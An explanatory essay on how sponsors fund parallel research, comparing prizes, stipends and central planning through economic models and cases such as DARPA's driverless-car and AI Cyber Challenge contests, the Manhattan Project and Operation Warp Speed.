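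Starting with fewer trials and adding more in later periods can be cheaper, because an early success makes the larger batches unnecessary. In an earlier calculation by Scherer, each project had a 5 percent chance of success and the planner wanted a 95 percent chance overall within six periods. The cheapest schedule ran 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17.

More valuable goals justify running more trials at once, because each year of delay loses larger benefits. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, find that expensive tests favour working in sequence and slow tests favour working in parallel. When new technology made it much cheaper to produce and test chemical compounds, drug companies went from testing 5 or 10 at a time to testing hundreds or thousands. In the car industry, computer simulation has made some tests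 cheaper and almost instantaneous. The lower cost favours larger batches, but the faster results favour smaller ones, so batches could grow or shrink overall.

Stopping early is less valuable if the sponsor can use more than one success. Scherer illustrates this with a simulated dartboard of 100 cells, where most cells hold small payoffs and a few hold very large ones. Hitting a cell again adds nothing, and every throw costs the same. At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts on average. A player whose darts land at random did best with 50, though the averages, taken over only 40 simulated boards, were erratic.

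The random throws are independent, but Scherer warns that a single organisation's trials may not be, because the organisation may favour certain broad approaches. This is a reason to use independent teams even when a planner could run every trial itself, but only if the teams approach the problem differently.

### When firms know their own costs

Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, compare independence with central control more directly. In their model, two firms can each do the same job, and each knows its own cost but not its rival's. A firm that enters always succeeds, and only one success is needed, so if both enter, the second investment is wasted.

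Each firm would like to enter alone, so each has some reason to wait and see what the other does. According to the reading notes *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010), a low-cost firm enters before a high-cost one. The low-cost firm expects a larger profit, so it loses more by delaying. Letting firms decide independently thus tends to select the lower-cost firm without anyone having to ask about costs. However, two low-cost firms may enter together, and two high-cost firms may both delay.

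In this example, the job is worth 1 and each firm is equally likely to have a low or a high cost. Low-cost firms enter immediately. If neither firm has entered, each high-cost firm enters with probability 0.5 in every later period until at least one has entered. The discount factor is 0.95, so one unit next period is worth 0.95 now. The table shows the average surplus (the value of the job minus both firms' costs) for two pairs of costs.

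| | Chance | Costs of 0.2 and 0.8 | Costs of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms have low costs | 25% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| One low, one high | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both firms have high costs | 25% | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| **Average with independent firms** | | **0.53** | **0.40** |
| Planner choosing a firm blindly | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Planner who knows both costs | | 0.65 | 0.55 |

With costs of 0.2 and 0.8, independence does slightly better than a planner who picks a firm at random, because the savings from using the cheaper firm outweigh the duplication and delay. With costs of 0.4 and 0.6, the planner does better, because choosing the more expensive firm matters much less while duplication still wastes at least 0.4.

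The entry probability of 0.5 is fixed here to keep the example simple, but Bolton and Farrell derive it from the firms' incentives. The reading notes *Bolton Farrell (1990)* give the formula as

p = (λ − S) / (λ − μ),

where S is the high-cost firm's cost, λ is what a firm earns before costs if it enters alone, and μ is what each earns if both enter. If a lone entrant earns the full value of 1 and two entrants compete it all away, a firm with a cost of 0.8 enters with probability 0.2, and one with a cost of 0.6 with probability 0.4. The surplus from independence then becomes 0.57 for the first pair of costs and 0.41 for the second. The ranking is the same as before, with independence better in the first case and the planner better in the second.

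In both cases, an informed planner would do better than independent firms. A sponsor might therefore ask for fixed-price bids, so that a firm that understates its cost bears the loss. This works best if the sponsor can specify the job and check the result. If no court can verify the quality of the research, a low bidder could win the contract and deliver poor work.

The model also treats duplication as more wasteful than it would be in most research contests, where a second team insures the sponsor against the first one's failure. Bolton and Farrell find that even without this benefit, the coordination problems disappear as the number of firms becomes very large, provided everyone knows the distribution of costs, but that result is little help to a sponsor with five teams.

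### One gatekeeper or several

A planner also decides which ideas to try, and it will make mistakes. In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared what they called hierarchies, where a project needs several approvals, with polyarchies, where any one of several evaluators can approve it.

If each evaluator independently accepts a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, a good project that can go to a second evaluator after a rejection has a 1 − 0.3² = 91 percent chance of approval. If it needs both evaluators' approval, the chance falls to 0.7² = 49 percent.

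| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 30% |
| Either of two can approve | 91% | 51% |
| Both must approve | 49% | 9% |

Which rule is best depends on how common good projects are and how costly each mistake is. If one proposal in ten is good, giving rejected projects a second chance adds 2.1 good projects and 18.9 bad ones per hundred proposals, compared with using a single evaluator. This is worthwhile if the gain from a good project is more than nine times the loss from a bad one. Below that ratio, requiring two approvals is better than the other two rules, provided anything is worth funding.

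Early research often meets this condition, because a failed trial costs little and a success may be worth a great deal. Later stages may not meet it. A sponsor could therefore let any one of several independent funders approve a prototype, but require two approvals before paying for full development. This fits Nelson's advice to explore widely while work is cheap.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds the cost of evaluation to the comparison and works out the best number of evaluators for each system. A polyarchy saves some of this cost by sending only rejected projects to a second evaluator, and a hierarchy does so by sending only accepted ones. In the example with one good proposal in ten, the first evaluator rejects 66 of every hundred proposals and accepts 34, so the polyarchy needs 166 evaluations and the hierarchy 134.

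An open contest resembles a polyarchy, since a team the sponsor would have rejected can still enter if it finds money elsewhere. But a second opinion adds little if every backer relies on the same experts. If all backers made the same mistakes, adding a second one would leave the share of good projects accepted at 70 percent.

### Knowledge the planner does not have

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to independent people comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about whole economies. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is never all in one place, because different people hold fragments of it. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as an underused machine or a ship with room for more cargo. These facts change quickly and are lost in statistics that group different things together. Hayek concluded that a central planner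 must find a way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

Research teams have knowledge of this kind too. A team may know that a key specialist will soon be free, that some equipment is idle, or that an unpublished experiment failed for a reason the team can now fix. The sponsor may know only how often such teams succeed on average.

The five teams in the earlier example each cost 8 and succeed 20 percent of the time on average. Suppose that two of them have a 35 percent chance, the other three have 10 percent, and only the teams know this. A planner who sees only the average would fund all five, at a cost of 40, for a 69 percent chance of success. Under a prize of 60, the weaker teams stay out, because even a lone entrant with a 10 percent chance would expect to win only 6, less than its cost of 8. The two stronger teams enter, giving a 58 percent chance of success for a total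 cost of 16. If a success is worth 100, the surplus is 42 under the prize and 29 under the plan.

Part of this gain goes to the two strong teams. The sponsor pays 34.7 on average under the prize, and the teams keep the excess over their costs as rent. Counting only its own spending, the sponsor nets 23 with the prize and 29 with the plan. Hayek's argument is therefore more persuasive for a government concerned with total costs than for a sponsor with a fixed budget. A smaller prize would leave less rent, but the sponsor would need to know something about the teams to set it correctly.

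Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best available scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. This limits how far the argument applies to research. A panel of experts may judge a research route as well as any team if the choice depends mainly on published science, but it is at a disadvantage if the choice depends on what a particular laboratory can do with its own people and equipment.

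People working independently also need some information about everyone else. Hayek argued that prices provide it in a market. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why. A research contest has no such price for each route. A team knows from the prize how much a success would earn, but it can't tell that four rivals have already chosen the same route unless the sponsor publishes the teams' routes.

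A planner might instead ask the teams what they know, but they may distort their answers to get the decision they want. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) examines this problem in a company whose divisions face different local conditions and whose managers pursue their own interests. As coordination becomes more important, managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore be best even when coordination matters a lot. This result may not carry over to a winner-take-all contest, because competing research teams have less reason to be candid with each other than divisions of one company do.

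### Urgency, shared learning and indivisible costs

A planner has a clearer advantage when time is short. Bolton and Farrell conclude that independence is worse in urgent problems if private information is relatively unimportant. In their model with two firms, a lone entrant earns the full value and two entrants earn nothing. If each firm's cost is either 0.26 or 0.74 and the discount factor is 0.95, independence gives a surplus of 0.52. If the job is worthless unless it is done in the first period, the surplus falls to 0.49, because two high-cost firms will both miss the deadline. A planner who picks a firm at random gets 0.50 in both cases. With costs of 0.2 and 0.8, finding the cheaper firm matters more, and independence does better than random choice even with that deadline.

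Hayek, by contrast, thought that an economy could adapt quickly only if the people who saw a change could act on it without first reporting to a central board. His view differs from Bolton and Farrell's partly because their planner gathers no information and just orders one firm to start. A planner who spent months comparing proposals would lose much of that speed advantage.

*Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) simulates a simple version of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Numbered agents start in random order and have to get into sequence. Under central control, they report their numbers to a coordinator, who places them in one step. Without a coordinator, neighbours compare numbers and swap places, which takes many steps. The central system is faster but suffers more from false reports, because an agent in the wrong place also displaces others.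 Its speed advantage depends on the coordinator processing every report in the time neighbours take for one round of comparisons, which is plausible for sorting numbers but less so for judging research proposals.

Planners can also prevent teams from repeating each other's failures. Suppose exactly one of ten methods works, and five teams have time to test two each. A planner can assign each method to one team and be certain to find the one that works. If the teams choose at random and keep their results private, each has a 20 percent chance of testing the right method, and the chance that at least one team tests it is 67 percent.

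The planner is certain to succeed only if the right method is on its list. If the list were only 60 percent likely to include it, and the teams knew of enough other methods for each to keep its 20 percent chance, independent attempts would be more likely to succeed. A sponsor could try to combine the two approaches by letting teams propose methods and requiring them to publish failures. But teams in a winner-take-all contest have reason to conceal what might help a rival, and news of many failures could discourage everyone when no one is sure the goal can be reached.

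Some costs are also too large to divide. Dasgupta and Maskin otherwise defend parallel research, but they say society should pursue only one project when the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification. If a sponsor has 100 to spend and a single well-equipped team would have a 50 percent chance of success, five teams with 20 each do equally well if each has a 13 percent chance. If each has only a 5 percent chance, their combined chance is 23 percent. When the expensive item is a test facility that several teams could use in turn, the sponsor can pay for it centrally and still let the teams choose what to test.

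## What programmes that mix stipends and prizes show

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has tried several ways of paying parallel teams. It ran two contests for driverless vehicles with a single prize and no research funding, then a third in which it funded some teams in advance. Its later AI Cyber Challenge paid teams at three stages. Two other American programmes, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, were centrally directed and paid for several routes to one goal.

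| Programme | Paid before results | Final reward | Reached the goal | Sponsor's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | Nothing | $1 million, unclaimed | None of 15 starters | About $11 million (estimate) |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Nothing | $2 million to the winner | 5 of 23 starters, 4 of them in time | $9.8 million |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Up to $1 million to each of 11 teams | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 6 of 11 finalists completed the course | $25.2 million |
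| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $1 million to each of 7 small companies, then $2 million to each of 7 finalists | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | 43 of 63 planted flaws repaired | $29.5 million in prizes |
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | The costs of every route | No prize | Uranium and plutonium bombs | $1.9 billion |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Development or manufacturing costs for 5 of 6 vaccines | Orders for doses | 3 vaccines authorized in the US by February 2021 | Up to $10.8 billion in first contracts |

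### Two desert races without stipends

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. The contest was a tournament with a minimum standard. DARPA (2006) told Congress that 106 teams applied, 15 vehicles started, and the best covered about 7 miles. Nobody met the standard, so DARPA did not award the prize.

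DARPA tried again 19 months later with a prize of $2 million and a 132-mile route. 195 teams applied, 35 of them for the second time. Teams could not charge expenses to a government contract, and they could use government-funded resources such as test ranges only if every team had the same access. DARPA judged 136 videos, visited 118 teams, tested 43 vehicles on a speedway and let 23 start the race. Five completed the route, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's car won by about 11 minutes and took the whole prize. Carnegie Mellon University's two vehicles came second and third and won no money.

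The 2005 contest cost DARPA about $7.8 million to run, on top of the prize, so the prize was only a fifth of its total spending. DARPA's later list of prize programmes gives $21.0 million for the Grand Challenge. If that figure covers both desert races, the 2004 race cost about $11 million.

None of these figures includes what the teams spent. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful teams relied on large donations of equipment and built vehicles that cost well over $1 million. If the 23 finalists of 2005 spent even $500,000 each on average, together they spent nearly six times the prize. DARPA got this work cheaply because car makers, universities and volunteers paid for it.

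Both contests were winner-take-all, so the jump from 7 miles to 132 provides little evidence about how to divide the money. Between the two races, the prize doubled, the number of applicants nearly doubled, and returning teams had 19 more months to work. The races show that a sponsor can attract many capable teams without stipends if those teams have other backers and other reasons to enter.

### Funded and unfunded teams in 2007

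The third contest, the Urban Challenge, required vehicles to drive 60 miles in traffic in under six hours and obey California's traffic laws. DARPA (2006) announced two ways to enter. A team could submit a proposal for up to $1 million in development money and give the government limited rights to the technology in return, or it could enter at its own expense. DARPA chose 11 teams for funding from more than 60 applicants, according to *CU Team to Build a Self-Driving Car for City Streets* (2006).

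Unlike a flat payment, this funding gave 11 teams an advantage over the others, so it could discourage unfunded teams as well as help funded ones.

DARPA also planned to pay unfunded teams $50,000 for reaching the qualifying event and $100,000 for reaching the final. Then its authority to award cash prizes expired, and in the autumn of 2006 it planned to give the winners trophies instead. In *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, PAVE, an unfunded team at Princeton University, wondered how many teams would enter without prize money. Shuldiner (2006) reported in *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge* that 78 teams had applied by mid-November, in addition to the 11 funded teams. In December, New Atlas (2006) reported that the Pentagon had approved prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 after all.

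At least some of the 78 teams must have applied expecting only a trophy, much as students in the experiment by Cason and colleagues made an effort when the prize was zero. But the total of 89 teams was less than half the 195 that applied in 2005. Any of three simultaneous changes may have kept teams away: the missing prize, the harder task or the prospect of racing against funded rivals.

The results favoured the funded teams at every stage.

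| | Funded teams | Unfunded teams |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 11 | 78 |
| Among the 36 semi-finalists | At least 10 | At most 26 |
| Started the final | 7 | 4 |
| Completed the course | 5 | 1 |
| Won a prize | 3 | 0 |

Carnegie Mellon won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech. The one unfunded finisher was Little Ben, a Toyota Prius entered by the University of Pennsylvania, Lehigh University and Lockheed Martin. At least two of the six finishers apparently exceeded the six-hour limit.

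A funded team was about 35 times as likely as an unfunded one to complete the course (45 percent against 1.3 percent). The money can't be credited with the whole difference, because DARPA funded the teams it expected to do well. They included Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had taken the first three places in 2005 without any research funding from DARPA. They also included Virginia Tech, Cornell, Caltech, the Golem Group and Oshkosh Truck, which had all reached the 2005 final. These teams would probably have beaten the average applicant without the money.

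Comparing only the finalists removes some of the difference in ability, since all 11 had passed the same tests. Five of the seven funded finalists completed the course, compared with one of the four unfunded ones. With so few vehicles, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison also leaves out any help the money gave teams in reaching the final.

Private resources differed too. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) describes entrants ranging from universities and corporations with millions of dollars to groups of five or six people who had modified their own cars. It concludes that better-funded cars generally drove better. DARPA's grant was often a small part of a team's total resources. Carnegie Mellon's partners included General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel. Urmson, Baker and colleagues, who built the winning car, suggest in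 *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) that DARPA's limits on funding pushed teams to find corporate sponsors.

A fairer test would compare the last few proposals DARPA accepted with the best few it rejected, since those teams should have been similar in ability. A sponsor with more good proposals than money could make the test fairer still by choosing among the borderline ones at random.

Team Gray's record counts against the idea that past success alone explains the results. The team, backed by an insurance company, came fourth in 2005. It entered again in 2007 without a grant and reached the qualifying event but not the final. This fits the view that funding mattered, but one team is weak evidence, especially since the task had changed from driving through a desert to driving in traffic.

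The Urban Challenge cost DARPA $25.2 million. DARPA's ledger shows that about $10.2 million went to the funded teams, $3.5 million to the prize winners and the remaining $11.5 million to running the event. It does not list the planned payments to unfunded qualifiers. Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia-Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007) explains that funded teams had to reach technical milestones to receive their grants. DARPA halved its contract with the defence company Raytheon in July 2007, shortly before it named the semi-finalists.

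Prizes have been an even smaller part of the spending on some later contests. DARPA's ledger lists $91.6 million for its Robotics Challenge, a contest to build disaster-response robots, and the final winners received $3.5 million of that. Much of the rest paid for equipment and for supporting teams in advance, so a sponsor who budgets only for the prize will run short. In 2012 DARPA gave about ten groups roughly $125,000 each and seven others between $500,000 and $1.8 million each.

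### Three rounds of payment in the AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA launched a contest to build software that would find and repair security flaws without human help. It originally planned a funded track and an open track, but by December it had replaced the funded track with a competition that would award up to seven small businesses $1 million each (DARPA, 2023).

DARPA based the first payment on each company's plan. A panel of government experts scored the concepts for feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and the quality of the written submission (DARPA, 2024). The seven winners received $7 million in all, and DARPA automatically moved the other applicants into the open track.

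The second payment rewarded performance. In August 2024 DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on five well-known pieces of software in which it had planted flaws. The seven highest-scoring teams each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems (DARPA, 2024). To accept the money, they had to agree to release their software under an open-source licence after the final.

The third payment came after the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists the prizes as $4 million for Team Atlanta, $3 million for Trail of Bits and $1.5 million for Theori. Together, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every finalist $50,000 in credits to use their AI models during development.

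DARPA had paid $21 million of the $29.5 million in prizes, or 71 percent, before the final began. Only the first $7 million resembled a grant. The $14 million for finalists was a reward for the semifinal, but once the final was under way it became a flat payment that no finalist could lose. The same money can therefore encourage effort at one stage and cover costs at the next.

This arrangement gave the first- and second-place teams the same total, $6 million, although their last payments differed. Team Atlanta, which entered through the open track and finished first, received $2 million and then $4 million. Trail of Bits, which won a small-business award and finished second, received $1 million, $2 million and $3 million.

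Four of the seven funded companies reached the final, along with three of the 30 or so other entrants. As with the vehicles, this shows that the panel could recognize promising teams, that its money helped them, or both. But in the final, the teams without the first payment did better. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list them first, third and fourth, and the funded companies second, fifth, sixth and seventh. Seven teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the order suggests that a panel reading proposals cannot reliably pick the winner. The panel was choosing among small businesses, so it may not have considered the winner, Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung.

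The teams also used different methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, Team Atlanta combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight repair programs. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and avoided the most expensive AI models. Five teams searched for flaws both directly with AI models and by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. The two teams that relied on fuzzing alone to prove flaws came sixth and seventh.

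Between the semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws the teams found rose from 37 to 86 percent, and the share they repaired rose from 25 to 68 percent. The $2 million payments probably helped, but AI models also improved during that year, and the organizers changed the rules and the test problems and gave the finalists three unscored practice rounds.

### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

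The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case of a planner paying for several routes at once. A bomb needed either uranium enriched in its rarer, lighter form or plutonium made in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which could be produced in time. The government's scientific advisers considered three ways of separating uranium (gas diffusion, electromagnets and centrifuges) and two kinds of reactor, and recommended pursuing all five.

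The managers dropped the centrifuge late in 1942, when the other methods looked more promising, and later added a fourth separation method, thermal diffusion. They began building the huge gas diffusion plant before anyone had made a satisfactory version of its most important part, the porous barrier that the gas had to pass through.

The government offered no prize for the first route to succeed. It reimbursed the companies that built and ran the plants, and DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. According to official accounts, spending to the end of 1945 was about $512 million on gas diffusion, $478 million on electromagnetic separation, $16 million on thermal diffusion and $390 million on the plutonium plant. These four routes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the project's $1.9 billion.

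Central control let the managers combine separation methods in a way the planners had not fully foreseen. No single method produced enough highly enriched uranium in time, so in 1945 the managers connected them. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gas diffusion enriched it further and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Three teams competing for one prize would have had little reason to hand over their half-finished material. The plutonium route succeeded separately, and by August 1945 the project had made both uranium and plutonium bombs.

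The project does not show that a central plan always works this well, because it is famous for having succeeded and it had almost unlimited money and a wartime claim on people and materials. Even with those resources, the expense of each plant limited how many routes the sponsor could take to full scale.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government wanted a Covid-19 vaccine within months. Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the health and defence departments, supported six candidates, two for each of three technologies.

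| Developer | Technology | First US contracts | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, payable on delivery | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion for development and doses | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1.46 billion for development and doses | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for development and doses | None |
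| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for development and doses | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for development and doses | None |

The outcomes differed partly by technology. Both mRNA vaccines won authorization within a week of each other, while neither protein vaccine was ready during the first year of vaccination. Had the government backed six protein vaccines, it might have had none that year. Britain authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine in December 2020, but the United States never did.

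Unlike the other five companies, Pfizer paid for its own trials and would have received nothing from the contract if its vaccine had failed. Its partner BioNTech, however, had support from the German government. Pfizer was also the first to win authorization, so advance payment was unnecessary for at least one company. But Pfizer was among the world's largest drug makers and could afford to lose a billion dollars or more, while Moderna and Novavax had never brought a product to market. These differences between the companies again prevent a simple comparison of the payment schemes.

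The government could use several successful vaccines, unlike a contest sponsor who can use only one winner. No single company could quickly make enough doses for everyone, and if the country had relied on one vaccine, a safety problem might have left it with no supply. The government therefore ordered doses from several companies instead of giving one the whole reward.

### Why these sponsors paid before results

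A drug company normally waits for trial results before it builds a large factory, because a factory for a failed vaccine is worth little. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to start manufacturing while trials were still running. The government lost the money if a vaccine failed, but the first doses were ready months earlier if it succeeded.

Suppose a factory costs C, the vaccine works with probability p, and building early brings forward benefits worth D. Building early wastes C if the vaccine fails and gains D if it works, so it is worthwhile when pD > (1 − p)C, or

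D > C × (1 − p) / p.

If a factory costs $1 billion and the chance of success is 50 percent, the months saved must be worth more than $1 billion. At a 20 percent chance, they must be worth more than $4 billion. In a pandemic that was disrupting most of the economy, a few months could easily be worth that much.

A large enough prize could in principle produce the same investment. Suppose six companies must each spend $1 billion, each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and those that succeed are equally likely to win a single prize. At least one succeeds 98 percent of the time, so a prize of about $6.1 billion would let all six break even on average. The government's expected cost would be $6 billion, the same as paying for all six projects directly. But each company would have to raise $1 billion in advance and would lose it about five times out of six. Few could raise the money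 on those terms, and risk-averse companies would want a larger prize.

Companies might also doubt that the government would pay the prize. Once a company has built its factory, it will accept any price above the cost of making another dose, and a government under public pressure may offer no more than that. A signed order like Pfizer's removes much of this risk, because the price is fixed before the company invests. But it does not provide cash during development, which smaller companies also need. Paying in advance solves both problems, but it moves the risk of failure to the taxpayer.

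The same reasoning applies to the Manhattan Project, which had even larger costs and no other possible customer. It applies much less to the desert races, where a team could start with a used car and borrowed equipment, and where a year's delay would have done the army little harm.

### Small payments, a cut, larger payments and a prize

The AI Cyber Challenge comes close to a general design that combines these approaches. In that design, the sponsor pays many teams a small amount, selects a few based on their early work, pays those few more and offers a prize at the end. With a budget of 100, for example, it could pay 20 teams 1 each, pay the best four another 10 each and offer a final prize of 40. Paying all 20 teams for both stages would cost 220 before any prize.

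The small payments fix the main weakness of winner-take-all contests for teams without cash, because they let a team with a good idea build something it can show. They also let the sponsor look at many approaches while each is still cheap, as Nelson recommended. But they attract teams that mainly want the fee, and screening applicants by written proposal rewards skill at writing proposals. Three of the seven companies that won DARPA's first $1 million payments did not reach the final.

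A cut limits how much such teams can collect and, unlike an unconditional stipend, gives every team a reason to work early. But when surviving the cut is worth a lot, teams work towards the test used for the cut instead of the goal. In the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, the top seven teams each earned $2 million and the rest earned nothing. A team whose system could comfortably come fifth had little to gain from an ambitious change that might break it.

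The test may also be flawed. In DARPA's semifinal, a system generally had to prove that a flaw existed to earn credit for repairing it. Zhang and colleagues report that this handicapped systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organizers corrected the rule for the final by checking repairs against the proofs found by all the teams, but this came too late for any team already eliminated in the semifinal.

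Early cuts are especially hard on slow starters. Suppose ten teams enter, each with an independent chance of eventual success. Eight use a familiar method and have a 10 percent chance each. The other two use an unfamiliar method and have a 40 percent chance each, but their early prototypes perform badly.

| How the sponsor chooses five teams | Chance of at least one eventual success |
|---|---|
| Best early prototypes | 41% |
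| Lottery | 59% |
| Two places reserved for unfamiliar methods | 74% |

The early test does worse than a lottery here because it favours teams with a head start. Stanford's team won DARPA's 2005 desert race. It formed in July 2004, a month after DARPA announced the contest, and first tested a complete system that December. If DARPA had kept only the teams with a working vehicle in autumn 2004, it would have eliminated Stanford.

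DARPA found that its cuts in 2005 worked well, since teams that scored highly on videos and site visits also tended to do well in the desert. This evidence is incomplete because the rejected teams did not get to compete there. DARPA did allow for some slow starters by naming nine alternates after its May visits, visiting them again in August and admitting three to the qualifying event.

Larger payments to the surviving teams cover costs that would otherwise deter them, such as a year's salaries for a team of engineers. They also concentrate the money on fewer teams, so the sponsor avoids paying repeatedly for set-up and for weak duplicates. But a sponsor who picks the four highest-scoring teams might fund the same idea four times. Operation Warp Speed avoided this by backing two vaccines of each kind. Once a team has received the larger payment, the money gives it no further reason to work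 hard unless the sponsor ties it to milestones.

The final prize restores that reason. It must be large compared with what the team could gain from other work, but it need not cover the team's full cost, because the earlier payments covered much of it. It also brings back the usual effects of rewarding rank, including secrecy and gambling, though by then the sponsor has seen that the finalists can do the work. A prize for winning does nothing to get the result used. DARPA and its partner, a federal health research agency, added $1.4 million for teams to integrate their systems into real software after the final.

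A sponsor can reduce the damage from its mistakes by letting teams it turned down continue at their own expense. In 2007 teams without a grant could still enter, and one such team's car, Little Ben, completed the course. In the AI Cyber Challenge the winner came from the open track. But this helps only teams with other funding, so a slow starter without a backer still depends on the sponsor's early judgement.
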